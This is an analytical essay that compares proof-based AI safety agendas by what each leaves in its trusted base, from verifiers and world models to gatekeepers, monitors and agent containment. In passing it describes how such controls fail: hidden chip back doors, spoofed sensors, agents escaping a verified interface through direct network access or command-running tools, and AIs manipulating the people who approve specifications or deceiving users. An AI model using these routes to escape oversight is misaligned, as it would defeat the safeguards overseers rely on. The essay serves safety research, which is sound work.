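# Trusted computing base size as a yardstick for comparing proof-based AI safety agendas

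## What is a trusted base, and what does a proof leave in it?

Several AI safety research programmes, or agendas, aim to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within certain bounds. Some concern software that an AI has written, some the interface between an AI and its surroundings, and some the effects of an AI's actions on the world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups such work under guaranteed safety by design, which includes building systems from verified components, in chains that start at the hardware. Each agenda promises a proof that a machine can check. Each proof also rests on things that nobody has proved: the program that checks it, the computer that runs the checker, the description of the world in which the theorem holds, and the people who decided what to prove. Together, all such things form the trusted base of the guarantee.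 Other things equal, a smaller trusted base seems better, so its size is a possible yardstick for comparing the agendas.

Much of the yardstick's appeal comes from the difference between finding a proof and checking one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be enormous, while checking a finished proof means going through its steps once. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) build a safety strategy on this difference in *Provably safe systems*. An AI would write software together with a proof that the software meets some requirement. Even an opaque or hostile AI could not produce a valid proof of a false theorem, because none exists. They say the AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker", which can be short enough for people to read in full (they cite one of 300 lines). Their proposal also calls for tamper-proof hardware and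 reliable sensors, and they place the core of the system's security in the hardware that checks the proofs.

### Origins in computer security

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write their own programs and might be hostile. No commercial operating system could keep such users apart. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported that every known attempt by test teams to break into these systems had succeeded. He added that a failed attempt would have proved little, since nobody could tell whether the testers had found all the flaws.

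Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The Honeywell operating system GCOS III, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too big for that. In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equated "small enough" with provable correctness. Smallness was thus first a precondition for analysis, a more modest use than ranking systems. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned it into a general design principle called economy of mechanism. They held that protection mechanisms should be small and simple because finding their flaws takes line-by-line inspection, which works only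 on small designs.

The phrase "trusted computing base" came a few years later. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined it as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system", though some accounts credit the phrase to Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*. Rushby explained how the base grows. Suppose an operating system's core, the security kernel, enforces the military rule that a program running at a high classification must not alter or delete anything at a lower one, since it could leak secrets that way. The program that queues documents for the printer has to read documents at every level, so it runs at the highest. After printing an unclassified document, it has to delete the file, which the rule forbids. Designers therefore exempted the queueing program, and then backup programs and parts of the network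 software, and security came to depend on each exempt program as well. Rushby took the trusted computing base to be the kernel plus all of these programs. Designers had to verify the whole combination, but nobody had a formal account of what to prove about it.

Rushby proposed dividing systems so that little of the software needed trust. In a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network, the large program that handles messages can remain unverified if a small "censor" inspects the one channel that bypasses the encryption. But in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (1984), he still found kernels "rather large, complex, and unstructured".

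The lasting definition of a trusted computing base comes from the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's evaluation criteria of 1983, revised in 1985. It defines the base as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. The Orange Book calls for a base as simple as its functions permit, and warns that confidence in the base becomes harder to reach as the amount of code in it grows.

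Under that definition, a machine has a trusted base only relative to a security policy, because the base consists of the mechanisms that enforce the policy. The same machine can therefore have a much larger base for one policy than for another. Nibaldi noted that the precise policy would depend largely on the application and the organisation, and Anderson noted that different uses, environments and threats would lead to different models of a secure system.

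A component is "trusted", in the technical sense, if its failure could break the policy. It is trustworthy if it is unlikely to fail. GCOS III was trusted, since the separation of users depended on it, but it was plainly not trustworthy, since testers had broken into it several times. A component can also be trustworthy without being trusted. *Containment Verification* (2026), a recent proposal for placing a verified boundary around an AI agent, leaves the AI model, its training and its prompts outside the trusted base. The model may be well behaved, but the guarantee does not depend on that. It depends on, among other things, the policy at the boundary, the tools that check and compile the code, and the assumption that every real effect of the agent passes through the boundary. A list of trusted components shows which failures could break the policy, but not how likely they are.

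### A proof about a payment program

To see how the parts of a modern proof work together, suppose a firm lets an AI write a program that pays the firm's suppliers, and wants to be sure that no more than $10,000 leaves its account in a day.

The firm first needs a specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Let *L* be the limit, 1,000,000 cents, and let *s* be the total the program has sent today, also in cents. The specification is that *s* ≤ *L* at all times. The program sets *s* to 0 each morning. When a request to pay an amount *a* arrives, the program tests whether *s* + *a* ≤ *L*. If so, it sends *a* and adds *a* to *s*; otherwise, it refuses the request.

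The proof is by induction. In the morning *s* = 0, which is below *L*. Assume that *s* ≤ *L* before some request. Either the program refuses and *s* doesn't change, or it pays, in which case the test has ensured that the new total is at most *L*. So *s* ≤ *L* after every request.

A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a finished proof written in a formal language. People often write such proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, a large program that helps to search for proofs and fills in tedious steps. In many assistants, only a small part, the kernel, decides what counts as a theorem. (It shares only its name with an operating system's kernel, along with the motive of gathering critical functions in one small place.) Errors in the search tools around the kernel, or in an AI that does their work, usually just produce a proof that the kernel rejects. An error that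 lets the kernel accept something false is called a soundness bug, and it casts doubt on every theorem the kernel has approved.

The firm could also use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. To prove the induction step, the firm has the solver search for values of *s* and *a* such that *s* ≤ *L* and *s* + *a* ≤ *L*, but the new total exceeds *L*. The solver reports that there are none. Anyone who accepts this report without checking it adds the entire solver to the trusted base, and solvers tend to be large and heavily optimised. Some solvers, however, can write out a certificate, a record of their reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check. That program then replaces the solver in the trusted base.

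A proof can also come with the software it certifies. In George Necula's proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s that Tegmark and Omohundro draw on, the recipient checks the proof before running the software. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) favours the same arrangement for AI decisions. Its main theorem is that no fixed formal system can certify every valid behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. This limit is fairly harmless for the trusted base, because it makes a verifier reject some safe actions, whereas a soundness bug could let unsafe ones through.

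So far, the proof is only about a number in a computer's memory. Extending it to the firm's bank account requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Here the world model might be the single assumption that each payment instruction moves the stated amount exactly once and that money leaves the account in no other way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which gives the most general definition of this kind of safety, uses three components: a world model, a specification and a verifier. It defines the guarantee as the system satisfying the specification with respect to the world model. The world model need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. The firm's model does not meet this standard because it rules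 out duplicate payments. If the connection drops and the bank carries out a $10,000 payment twice, $20,000 leaves the account, but *s* is still 1,000,000 and the theorem about *s* is still true.

### The guarantee as a conditional

What the firm has, then, is a conditional. If every member of the trusted base *B* behaves as assumed, property *P* holds:

*b*₁ ∧ *b*₂ ∧ … ∧ *b*ₙ → *P*

Here *b*ᵢ is the statement that member number *i* behaves as assumed, and *P* is the statement that at most $10,000 leaves the account in a day. *P* can still hold when a member fails, since a faulty checker may have accepted a proof that happened to be correct. But if *P* is false, at least one member must have failed. So if more than $10,000 leaves the account in a day while every member on the list has behaved as assumed, the list is incomplete.

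The inventory below comes from working outward through the example, and follows no published standard.

| Member of the base | Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or certificate checker | It accepts only valid proofs | A soundness bug lets a false theorem through |
| Solver, where it gives no certificate | Its answers are right | It misses a case in which the total exceeds *L* |
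| Formal account of the programming language | Programs behave as the account describes | The proof uses unlimited integers and the program does not |
| Compiler and runtime software | The machine code matches the source code | The compiler removes the test |
| Hardware and operating system | They execute the code faithfully and protect its memory | Another program resets *s* to 0 at noon |
| Installation | The program in use is the one in the proof | Someone installs an unproved update |
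| World model | Each instruction moves the right amount once, by the only route | The bank repeats a payment |
| Specification and its authors | The formal statement matches what the firm wants | A thief collects $10,000 a day for a month |
| Readers of the result | They know what the theorem covers | A manager sees "verified" and connects a second account |

The line about the programming language is easy to underrate. Suppose the computer stores *s* and *a* as signed 32-bit numbers, the largest of which is 2,147,483,647. The program has paid out one cent today, and a request arrives for 2,147,483,647 cents. The sum is too large by one, and on ordinary hardware it wraps around to −2,147,483,648. This is below *L*, so the test succeeds and the program sends $21,474,836.47. The induction contains no mistake. It is a proof about integers of unlimited size, and the program uses a different kind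 of number. (Had the AI written the test as *a* ≤ *L* − *s*, this request would have failed it.)

With the last two members, *P* can be true and the firm can still be harmed. For example, the thief who takes $10,000 a day never exceeds the limit. A specification is adequate if it says what its writers meant. No proof can settle whether it does, because one side of the comparison is an intention. A proof can show that a detailed specification follows from a simpler one, which is often worth doing, but somebody still has to judge whether the simpler one is adequate.

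What the trusted base contains also depends on the property *P*. If the firm had asked that money go only to approved suppliers, the base would have included the supplier list and the clerk who maintains it instead of the arithmetic on *s*. This complicates any comparison between agendas that prove different things.

### Why the list is longer than in computer security

Only part of this inventory would have counted as a trusted computing base in the older sense, which covers software and hardware. The founders of the field deliberately left the rest out. Anderson assumed for his reference monitor that the system had correctly identified every user, that guards and locks protected the equipment, and that the hardware worked. Nibaldi explicitly excluded administrative, physical and personnel measures, and referred readers to the Defense Department's existing directive on them. But the division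 was never quite strict. Anderson wanted compilers certified free of hidden entrances, or their output checked independently, and wanted cleared staff to write the critical modules. The Orange Book acknowledged that the base can do its job only if administrators enter the right clearances.

Still, the access-control work could rely on existing institutions, and above all on an existing policy. The rules for handling classified documents were older than the computers. Turning them into mathematics was hard, as the trouble with the printer shows, but the work started from written regulations. No such regulations exist for a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct", which Tegmark and Omohundro mention as an example of what someone may eventually have to formalise, before they turn to easier problems. Access control also concerns events inside a computer. A guarantee about drones or DNA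 synthesis needs a model of the world outside the computer, and that model can be wrong even if all the software is correct.

Another reason to include people on the list is that they may be open to manipulation. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of the specification, with an AI helping to make sure it covers everything desirable. In the same paper, they expect advanced AIs to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. If they are right about both, an adversary could attack the person who approves the specification, just as it could attack a compiler. Leaving that person off the list would then make the base look smaller without making the guarantee any safer.

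## What must be trusted when the guarantee is about the outside world?

In the payment example, one assumption about the bank linked the theorem to the money. A guarantee that an AI will not black out a city or help someone make a virus needs many more such assumptions. Somebody has to write them down, learn them from data, or build machines that make them true. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* groups together several agendas that attempt this, including Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems, and Scientist AI, a proposal by the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

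### From outputs to outcomes

Without a world model, a proof can only cover the relation between an AI's inputs and its outputs. For example, if an AI controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre tank of acid, its program alone may be enough to prove that it never requests more than 5 litres a minute. Proving that the tank never overflows also requires a description of the tank.

Suppose the AI decides once a minute and opens the valve only when its gauge shows 90 litres or less. In the world model, the valve opens and closes as commanded, acid enters by no other route, and the gauge is never wrong by more than 4 litres. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. When the valve opens, the tank holds at most 94 litres, so a minute later it holds at most 99. If the gauge could be wrong by 6 litres, the upper bound would be 101, and the proof would fail.

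The controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish what it outputs. The trusted base therefore includes the gauge, the pipes and the description of both instead of the AI. Most agendas in this family make the same substitution, though Scientist AI is a partial exception.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a verifier to deliver guarantees of different strengths, including a proof for all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows. A converging estimate can still be too low when someone uses it, even if every component works as designed, so the user must also trust that the computation has run long enough.

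### What the three scales leave trusted

The paper ranks approaches to world models, specifications and verifiers on three scales, by how much safety each approach would give if it succeeded. The right-hand columns below are inferences from its definitions.

| World model | Approach | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | None; assumptions lie hidden in the training data and the implementation | Future conditions resemble the training data |
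| Level 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions, including those for new situations |
| Level 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models of their own | Everything it generates beyond the tested cases |
| Level 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts and the science they rely on |
| Level 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | The laws, the measured starting state and the proof's checker |
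| Level 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The definition of "every possible world" |

Counting written assumptions about the surroundings would give Levels 0 and 5 the same score of zero, although they are at opposite ends of the scale. Neither has a world model. Level 0 relies on assumptions that nobody has written down, while at Level 5 the property must hold whatever the surroundings do. The limit on what the AI requests could meet the Level 5 requirement, but the limit on the tank could not, because rain could get in.

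At Level 4, a sound abstraction is a coarser description that permits everything physics allows, and possibly some things it rules out. The tank model replaces the motion of every molecule with one number, the volume. It is sound if it permits every change in volume that the molecules could produce in a minute. The paper argues that present physics is accurate enough for the purpose, provided the specification also keeps the system within the domains where the theories are known to hold, but the computation would be immense.

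Nobody has an accurate model of human behaviour, and such a model would itself amount to a very powerful AI. The paper instead lets a model specify a set of possible behaviours and has the verifier check every one. A model of the tank might allow workers to draw off anything from 0 to 20 litres a minute, without specifying how likely each amount is. The guarantee still depends on trusting that the set contains whatever people actually do. Widening the set makes this easier to trust but reduces what can be proved.

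| Specification | Approach | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | None | The AI's conduct as a whole |
| Level 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | The judges, and the choice of cases they saw |
| Level 2 | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | The interpreting AI |
| Level 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The authors, and the view that these properties are enough |
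| Level 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks link human concepts to physical states | The networks |
| Level 5 | Components that an AI writes and people audit | The auditors, and the way the components combine |
| Level 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | The authors of a much longer text |
| Level 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | The claim that it is complete |

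A higher level on this scale doesn't necessarily mean a smaller trusted base. "At most 100 litres" is a Level 3 specification that anyone can read. A Level 6 rule against harming people ranks higher because it promises more, but it needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and far more can go wrong in writing them. The paper also warns that a measurable stand-in for harm may track actual harm in normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable AI optimises against it. Learning the specification from data is difficult too, since most data sources are consistent with many different sets of preferences, even with unlimited data. A later section discusses how well people catch such errors.

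The verifier scale runs from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from improvised trials to automated searches that examine the AI's internal states. All of them require trusting that the AI behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. A Level 6 or 7 verifier would cover every input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time, and that formula becomes part of the trusted computing base. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which can be a formal proof that the probability is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. The paper recommends Level 8 or above, but considers Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because people can read the proof checker instead of the proof.

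A high score on one of the three scales doesn't make up for a low score on another. If the world model is a Level 1 simulator, even a proof that everyone can read applies only to the simulator. World models also cover very different things, though each would count as one item in an inventory of what must be trusted. In the paper's example of translating code between languages, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can do. For screening DNA orders, it is the relationship between molecular structure and disease, and for geoengineering, it is the dynamics of the climate.

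### Safeguarded AI: experts audit the model

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has tried to turn this framework into working tools. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act in the world only after a checker had accepted a proof. AI assistants would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. A training loop would turn a powerful AI into a network that is easier to verify, and another AI would search for a certificate. The checker would have its own formal proof of correctness. The theorem would be that, for every starting condition in a set *I*, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most *p*.

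Dalrymple calls the audited world models the "root of trust". His diagram limits the AI assistants that help write them to roughly human ability, while the AI that searches for proofs may be far more capable. The split makes sense because the checker can reject a bad proof but can't detect a misleading model, which people have to catch.

One sample specification in the thesis shows how much a single line can leave to trust. It requires that

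Pr(someone comes to harm with the AI in control, and would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

To evaluate this, the verifier runs the world model twice on the same unknown circumstances, once with the AI and once without. It therefore relies on a definition of harm, a probability distribution over the circumstances, and a model that is right about events that never happen. Nobody can check the model's predictions of those events directly, since only one of the two histories takes place. The formula leaves out harm that would have occurred without the AI, such as a blackout that an AI running a power grid fails to prevent.

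The design has two protections while the system is running. The first guards against unsafe actions by the AI. Before each action, a fast verifier checks whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already shown that it can bring the system to safety from that point. For the tank, the backup could be a device that shuts the valve. The second protection guards against errors in the model by monitoring whether incoming data still fit the proof's assumptions.

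The monitor complicates any attempt to measure a trusted base by counting. Let *w* be the statement that the main world model is right, *m* that the monitor notices in time if it is wrong, *r* that the backup then reaches a safe state, and *c* that everything else behaves as assumed. The guarantee changes from *c* ∧ *w* → *P* to

*c* ∧ (*w* ∨ (*m* ∧ *r*)) → *P*

Although the list has two more items, the guarantee is stronger because a wrong world model alone can no longer break it. How much stronger depends on how independent the parts are. The backup also needs a model, and if it relies on the same faulty gauge as the main controller, both may fail together.

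ARIA is no longer building much of this design. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why the agency had cancelled the machine learning strand. Dalrymple said that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire many of the needed skills anyway. In May 2026 the programme's new director set out a revised plan. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

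According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme has also shifted its applications towards cybersecurity. It has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Earlier projects on physical systems will continue to their scheduled end, and one of them gives an idea of the work behind an audited world model. To describe pharmaceutical supply chains, its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. The cybersecurity call stayed open in the autumn, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing gave 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off.

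The programme has turned to software, which shortens its list of assumptions about the world but also narrows what it promises. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for these projects, excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, supply-chain compromise and physical side channels. It estimates that attacks outside these categories account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It also warns that the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and the trusted computing base may rest on assumptions that fail in use, so an independent team will attack each system. The criteria for success include the clarity of the remaining trusted computing base but not its size, although the call favours extending proofs down into compiled code and hardware to shrink it.

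Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and the assumptions around them as AI makes proofs easier to produce. That seems right for the proofs themselves, though the new infrastructure may add other components that must be trusted. The plan is for fleets of AI agents to store theorems in a shared database that accepts them only with valid proofs. Anyone who uses a stored theorem without rechecking it also trusts the database to have preserved it correctly.

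### Provable contracts: machines enforce the rules

Tegmark and Omohundro rely less on describing the existing world than on rebuilding parts of it. They define a provable contract as a formal rule that secure hardware checks before a device acts, and provably compliant hardware as any device that such a contract governs. A provable meta-contract restricts how people may create or change contracts, for instance by requiring a vote.

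A DNA synthesiser, for example, might require a customer to submit each sequence with a proof that it satisfies the machine's contract. The machine would start only after a protected chip had checked the proof. Officials would follow the procedure in the meta-contract to add a newly discovered pathogen to the rule. Similar contracts would govern the laboratory's computers, the drones that could spread a virus, and the factories that make AI chips, so that an attacker would meet a barrier at every stage.

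For the software running on it, they write, compliant hardware would be like a law of physics. But that is true only while the device matches its mathematical description, and their own list of open problems shows how much this requires:

- **Chips.** A saboteur can hide a tiny capacitor in a chip, which a rare instruction gradually charges until it opens a back door. Protected manufacturing and secure tracking afterwards could prevent this, but they bring the factory and the supply chain into the trusted base. (A later section deals with hardware faults.)
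- **Tampering.** A device could carry sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and so on, and erase its secret keys when it detects an attack. The goal is a proof that it would detect every physically possible one. Such a proof needs a list of what is physically possible. An attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose, which would leave the rule intact but the device useless.
- **Sensors.** Someone can hack a single camera, so they suggest comparing several sensors. This helps only if the attacker can't deceive all of them at once. They also propose AI hardware that works only in permitted places, using a compliant GPS module. The module could work perfectly and still report the wrong place if someone sent it false satellite signals.
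- **Physics.** Any physical system can be approximated as a computation. Until someone bounds the error of the approximation, a proof about the computation doesn't carry over to the lock, motor or synthesiser.

They also give a general argument for insisting on proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that, since computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. For a finite mathematical description of a machine, either a proof or a violation does exist, but the hidden capacitor is not in the description. The back door may therefore open even if the proof that no program can open it is flawless.

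The trusted base depends on the rule, as with the payment program. If the contract forbids sequences on a list of known pathogens, people have to trust the list and the comparison method. Tegmark and Omohundro also imagine design software that produces only what is provably safe for humans, which would need a model of human biology. Under the simpler list rule, a customer might order harmless fragments from two fully compliant machines and join them at home into a forbidden sequence.

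Protecting society also requires assuming that no sufficiently powerful hardware escapes the scheme. They call for a global standard, since making one chip compliant doesn't stop people from using a stockpile of ordinary ones. Safeguarded AI has already faced a similar problem. ARIA says progress in AI refuted its hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Proofs about the systems behind a gatekeeper would still hold, but people could use other systems.

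### Scientist AI: a network estimates the risk

Bengio's Scientist AI would learn its world model from data. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the system, which is meant to have no goals of its own. Scientist AI would form theories that explain the data, and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about which theory is true. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate were too high.

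The method is Bayesian. Each theory *T* starts with a prior probability *P*(*T*). After the data *D*, its posterior probability is proportional to how well it predicted them:

*P*(*T* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *T*) *P*(*T*)

Suppose an AI proposes adding a new chemical to a city's water. Under one theory, which has a posterior of 0.95, the chance of harm is 0.0001. Under another, which has a posterior of 0.05, it is 0.4. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the plan.

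These calculations are usually intractable to do exactly because there are too many theories. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes two approximations. One trains a neural network to produce theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and the other keeps a population of candidate theories and reweights them as data arrive. Both should approach the right answer with more computation. But if the network in the water example has not yet found the second theory, its estimate is 0.0001 and the plan goes ahead. The paper suggests estimating the network's error by sampling, but a check that draws its theories from the same network could also miss the second theory.

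The average can also mislead when the calculation is exact, because the true theory may be one that currently looks improbable. Bengio and colleagues addressed this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), with bounds on the chance of harm according to the true theory. The argument for one such bound is short. Call the true theory τ. The ratio of its prior to its posterior, *P*(τ) / *P*(τ | *D*), starts at 1, and if the data really do come from τ, its expected value never rises above 1. A standard result, Ville's inequality, then says that the ratio has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of τ always stays above δ*P*(τ). Write *h*(*T*) for the chance of harm according to theory *T*. The largest value of *P*(*T* | *D*) *h*(*T*) over all theories is at least *P*(τ | *D*) *h*(τ), and therefore

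*h*(τ) ≤ max over *T* of [*P*(*T* | *D*) *h*(*T*)] / (δ *P*(τ))

The formula requires trust in the prior. It gives no bound if the prior assigns the true theory zero probability, and a useless one if the prior assigns it very little. With δ = 0.01 and a prior of 0.001 for the true theory, the denominator is 0.00001. In the water example the maximum is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the bound on the chance of harm is 2,000. To certify a risk below 1%, the maximum would have to be below one in ten million. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody can look up its prior, and anyone using the bound has to assume a minimum for it.

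The search for the maximum must also be trusted, since missing the most alarming theory makes the bound too low. With enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the true theory should come to dominate any rivals that make different predictions, but this doesn't establish how many observations are enough. A powerful AI may also change the world that the data describe.

Scientist AI therefore differs from the rest of the family in its trusted base. The base still excludes the AI that proposes actions, but it includes the network that estimates the risk, because no small checker can confirm that the network's posterior is right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts this approach at Level 2 for world models, or Level 4 if the models pass additional checks. If the theories are readable, people can inspect the ones the network produces, but not any it failed to produce.

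### Do all safety strategies need such assumptions?

One objection to all these agendas is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies in part that a world model can include its own uncertainty, for example as a chance of error at each step, so that poor knowledge gives a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. It also argues that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI carrying out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for that is predictable enough to model.

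This second reply is weaker than it looks. An attacker needs to predict how one successful plan will unfold, while the defender's model has to cover every plan that might succeed. The attacker's understanding could also be encoded in a network that no person can read, and harm can come from accidents.

The main reply is that the objection applies to every safety strategy, because they all rely on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model only makes those beliefs explicit. For example, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, it seems reasonable to infer a failure rate below one per million miles. But a company that relies on this test assumes, whether or not it writes this down, that conditions will stay the same. That assumption could fail, because other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

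This is a convincing answer to the charge that proof-based agendas are unusually dependent on assumptions. Writing assumptions down also lets regulators and critics dispute them. And the explicit object may be simpler than the alternative, just as the rules of chess are much shorter than a description of how to play it well. The paper accepts that whether the same holds for a hospital or an economy is an empirical question.

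The reply doesn't show that the assumptions are true, or that one agenda needs fewer of them than another. It also creates a problem for the yardstick, because if stating an assumption adds an item to the list, an agenda can look better when fewer of its assumptions are stated. The tank model in which the gauge may be wrong by 4 litres has one more line than a model that omits gauge error, but it is safer. Lists are comparable only if someone has searched equally hard for each agenda's unstated assumptions. The table below uses the same headings for each agenda and includes items that its authors may not have listed.

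| Agenda | Software | Chips and sensors | World model | Specification | People and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI, with an audited model and formal proof | Proof checker; software that runs the AI | Computers; sensors that supply the AI's inputs | Audited causal models and their stated uncertainty | Formal rules, from narrow limits to definitions of harm | Experts who audit; public bodies that set acceptable risk |
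| Safeguarded AI, 2024 design | Verified checker; version control; software that runs the network | Computers; sensors for the controller, monitor and backup | Audited models; the set of starting conditions; a weaker model for the backup | Definition of harm; "do nothing" baseline; probability limit | Reviewers of every change; groups that decide on deployment |
| Safeguarded AI, 2026 cybersecurity projects | Checker; any compilers and libraries below the proof | Processors, unless the proof reaches them | Threat model | Security properties | Specification authors; operators who configure the system |
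| Provable contracts and compliant hardware | Short proof checker; cryptography | Protected chips; tamper detection; clocks and location sensors | Physics of each device; limits on what attackers can do | Contracts and meta-contracts | Factories; voters who change contracts; enforcers of a global standard |
| Scientist AI | Network that approximates the posterior; search for dangerous theories | Computers; instruments that supply the data | Prior that includes the truth; enough data and computation | Definition of harm; risk threshold | Those who choose the prior, data and threshold |

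## What must be trusted when the guarantee is about software, an interface or a neural network?

A guarantee that covers only what happens inside a computer does not need most assumptions about tanks, diseases and human behaviour. Some agendas are limited to proofs that the software around an AI lets through only certain actions, that code written by an AI meets its specification, or that a neural network's output stays within certain bounds. These guarantees cover less than one about the outside world, so they usually need a smaller trusted base, but they still tend to depend on part of that world through an assumption about how the software runs.

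### Containment verification

An AI agent consists of a model and the software that carries out the model's requests, such as reading a file or starting another program. *Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon and Lav Varshney, proves properties of the software only. The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of a declared type. The proof therefore has to cover every action of that type, with any arguments and in any order, so even a more capable AI can't choose an action that the proof leaves out.

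Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Their policy allows the agent to read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that every event emitted by a simplified model of the system obeys the model's policy, whatever actions the AI returns. The second relates this model to a detailed description of the software. The model and the description must start in matching states. For every step the software can take, the model must be able to take a step with the same action and a corresponding event, leaving the two in matching states again. Whenever the model's step obeys the model's policy, the software's step must obey the real policy.

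The conclusion follows because each step in a run of the software has a counterpart in the model, and the counterpart obeys the policy, so the step does too. Suppose the AI asks for a password file outside the folder. In the model, such a request leads to a rejection that has no effect. If the software opened the file instead, that step would have no counterpart, and the proof that the software matches the model would fail.

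Both assumptions have been machine-checked for PocketFlow in the verification language Dafny. Applying the theorem to a running system also requires that every effect the agent can have on its surroundings pass through the modelled interface. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and no proof covers it. It fails if the agent can open a network connection directly. An approved tool that runs arbitrary commands is nearly as bad, because the interface would register one permitted call whatever the command did.

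Their own list of what stays trusted in the deployed system has these members:

- the policy
- the definitions of which states and events in the model correspond to which in the software
- effect exclusivity
- the code that turns the AI's raw output into an action of the declared type
- Dafny's verifier, and the compiler that translates the result into Python

The inventory of trusted components omits the Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware. The paper places them outside the theorem and recommends a sandbox to limit the damage if they fail. A full inventory has to include them, because a flaw in the operating system could let the agent read a forbidden file without any event occurring.

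The specification deserves particular suspicion because language models wrote most of it. Moon and Varshney ran three automatic tests to reject empty specifications, and they normally hid the source code from the AI that derived the safety properties. In one comparison, they showed it the code and used a template that didn't fit the program. The AI left one of the template's fields unused, which makes a safety rule worthless. For example, "every file in the record lies inside the folder" is true of an empty record, whatever the program reads. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three tests. Hiding the code prevented the failure in this case, but Moon and Varshney conclude that a further test is needed to catch it.

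Many harms fall outside the guarantee even if everything on the list works. An agent could deceive its user, or persuade an employee to approve a dangerous tool, using only messages that the policy permits. The theorem concerns an action's type, its arguments and the state of the system, none of which shows whether a message is honest. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and manipulation to other methods. The guarantee is therefore most useful for agents with a few narrow powers and least useful for an assistant whose main output is advice.

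### Other trusted bases for agents

This list is hard to compare with those of similar projects. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) proves that programs in a system for AI workflows never perform input or output before a series of permission checks. McCann used Rocq, a proof assistant with a small kernel, and lists four trusted items: the kernel, two libraries, a runtime that behaves as the model describes, and the absence of hidden effects.

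This list is shorter than Moon and Varshney's partly because it omits the permission rules. A bad rule could still let a harmful action through after every check had run. McCann does list the libraries, but Rocq's kernel can check their proofs like any others, so a reader mainly has to trust the library definitions that the theorem uses. Two careful authors can therefore produce lists of different lengths for similar systems because they follow different conventions.

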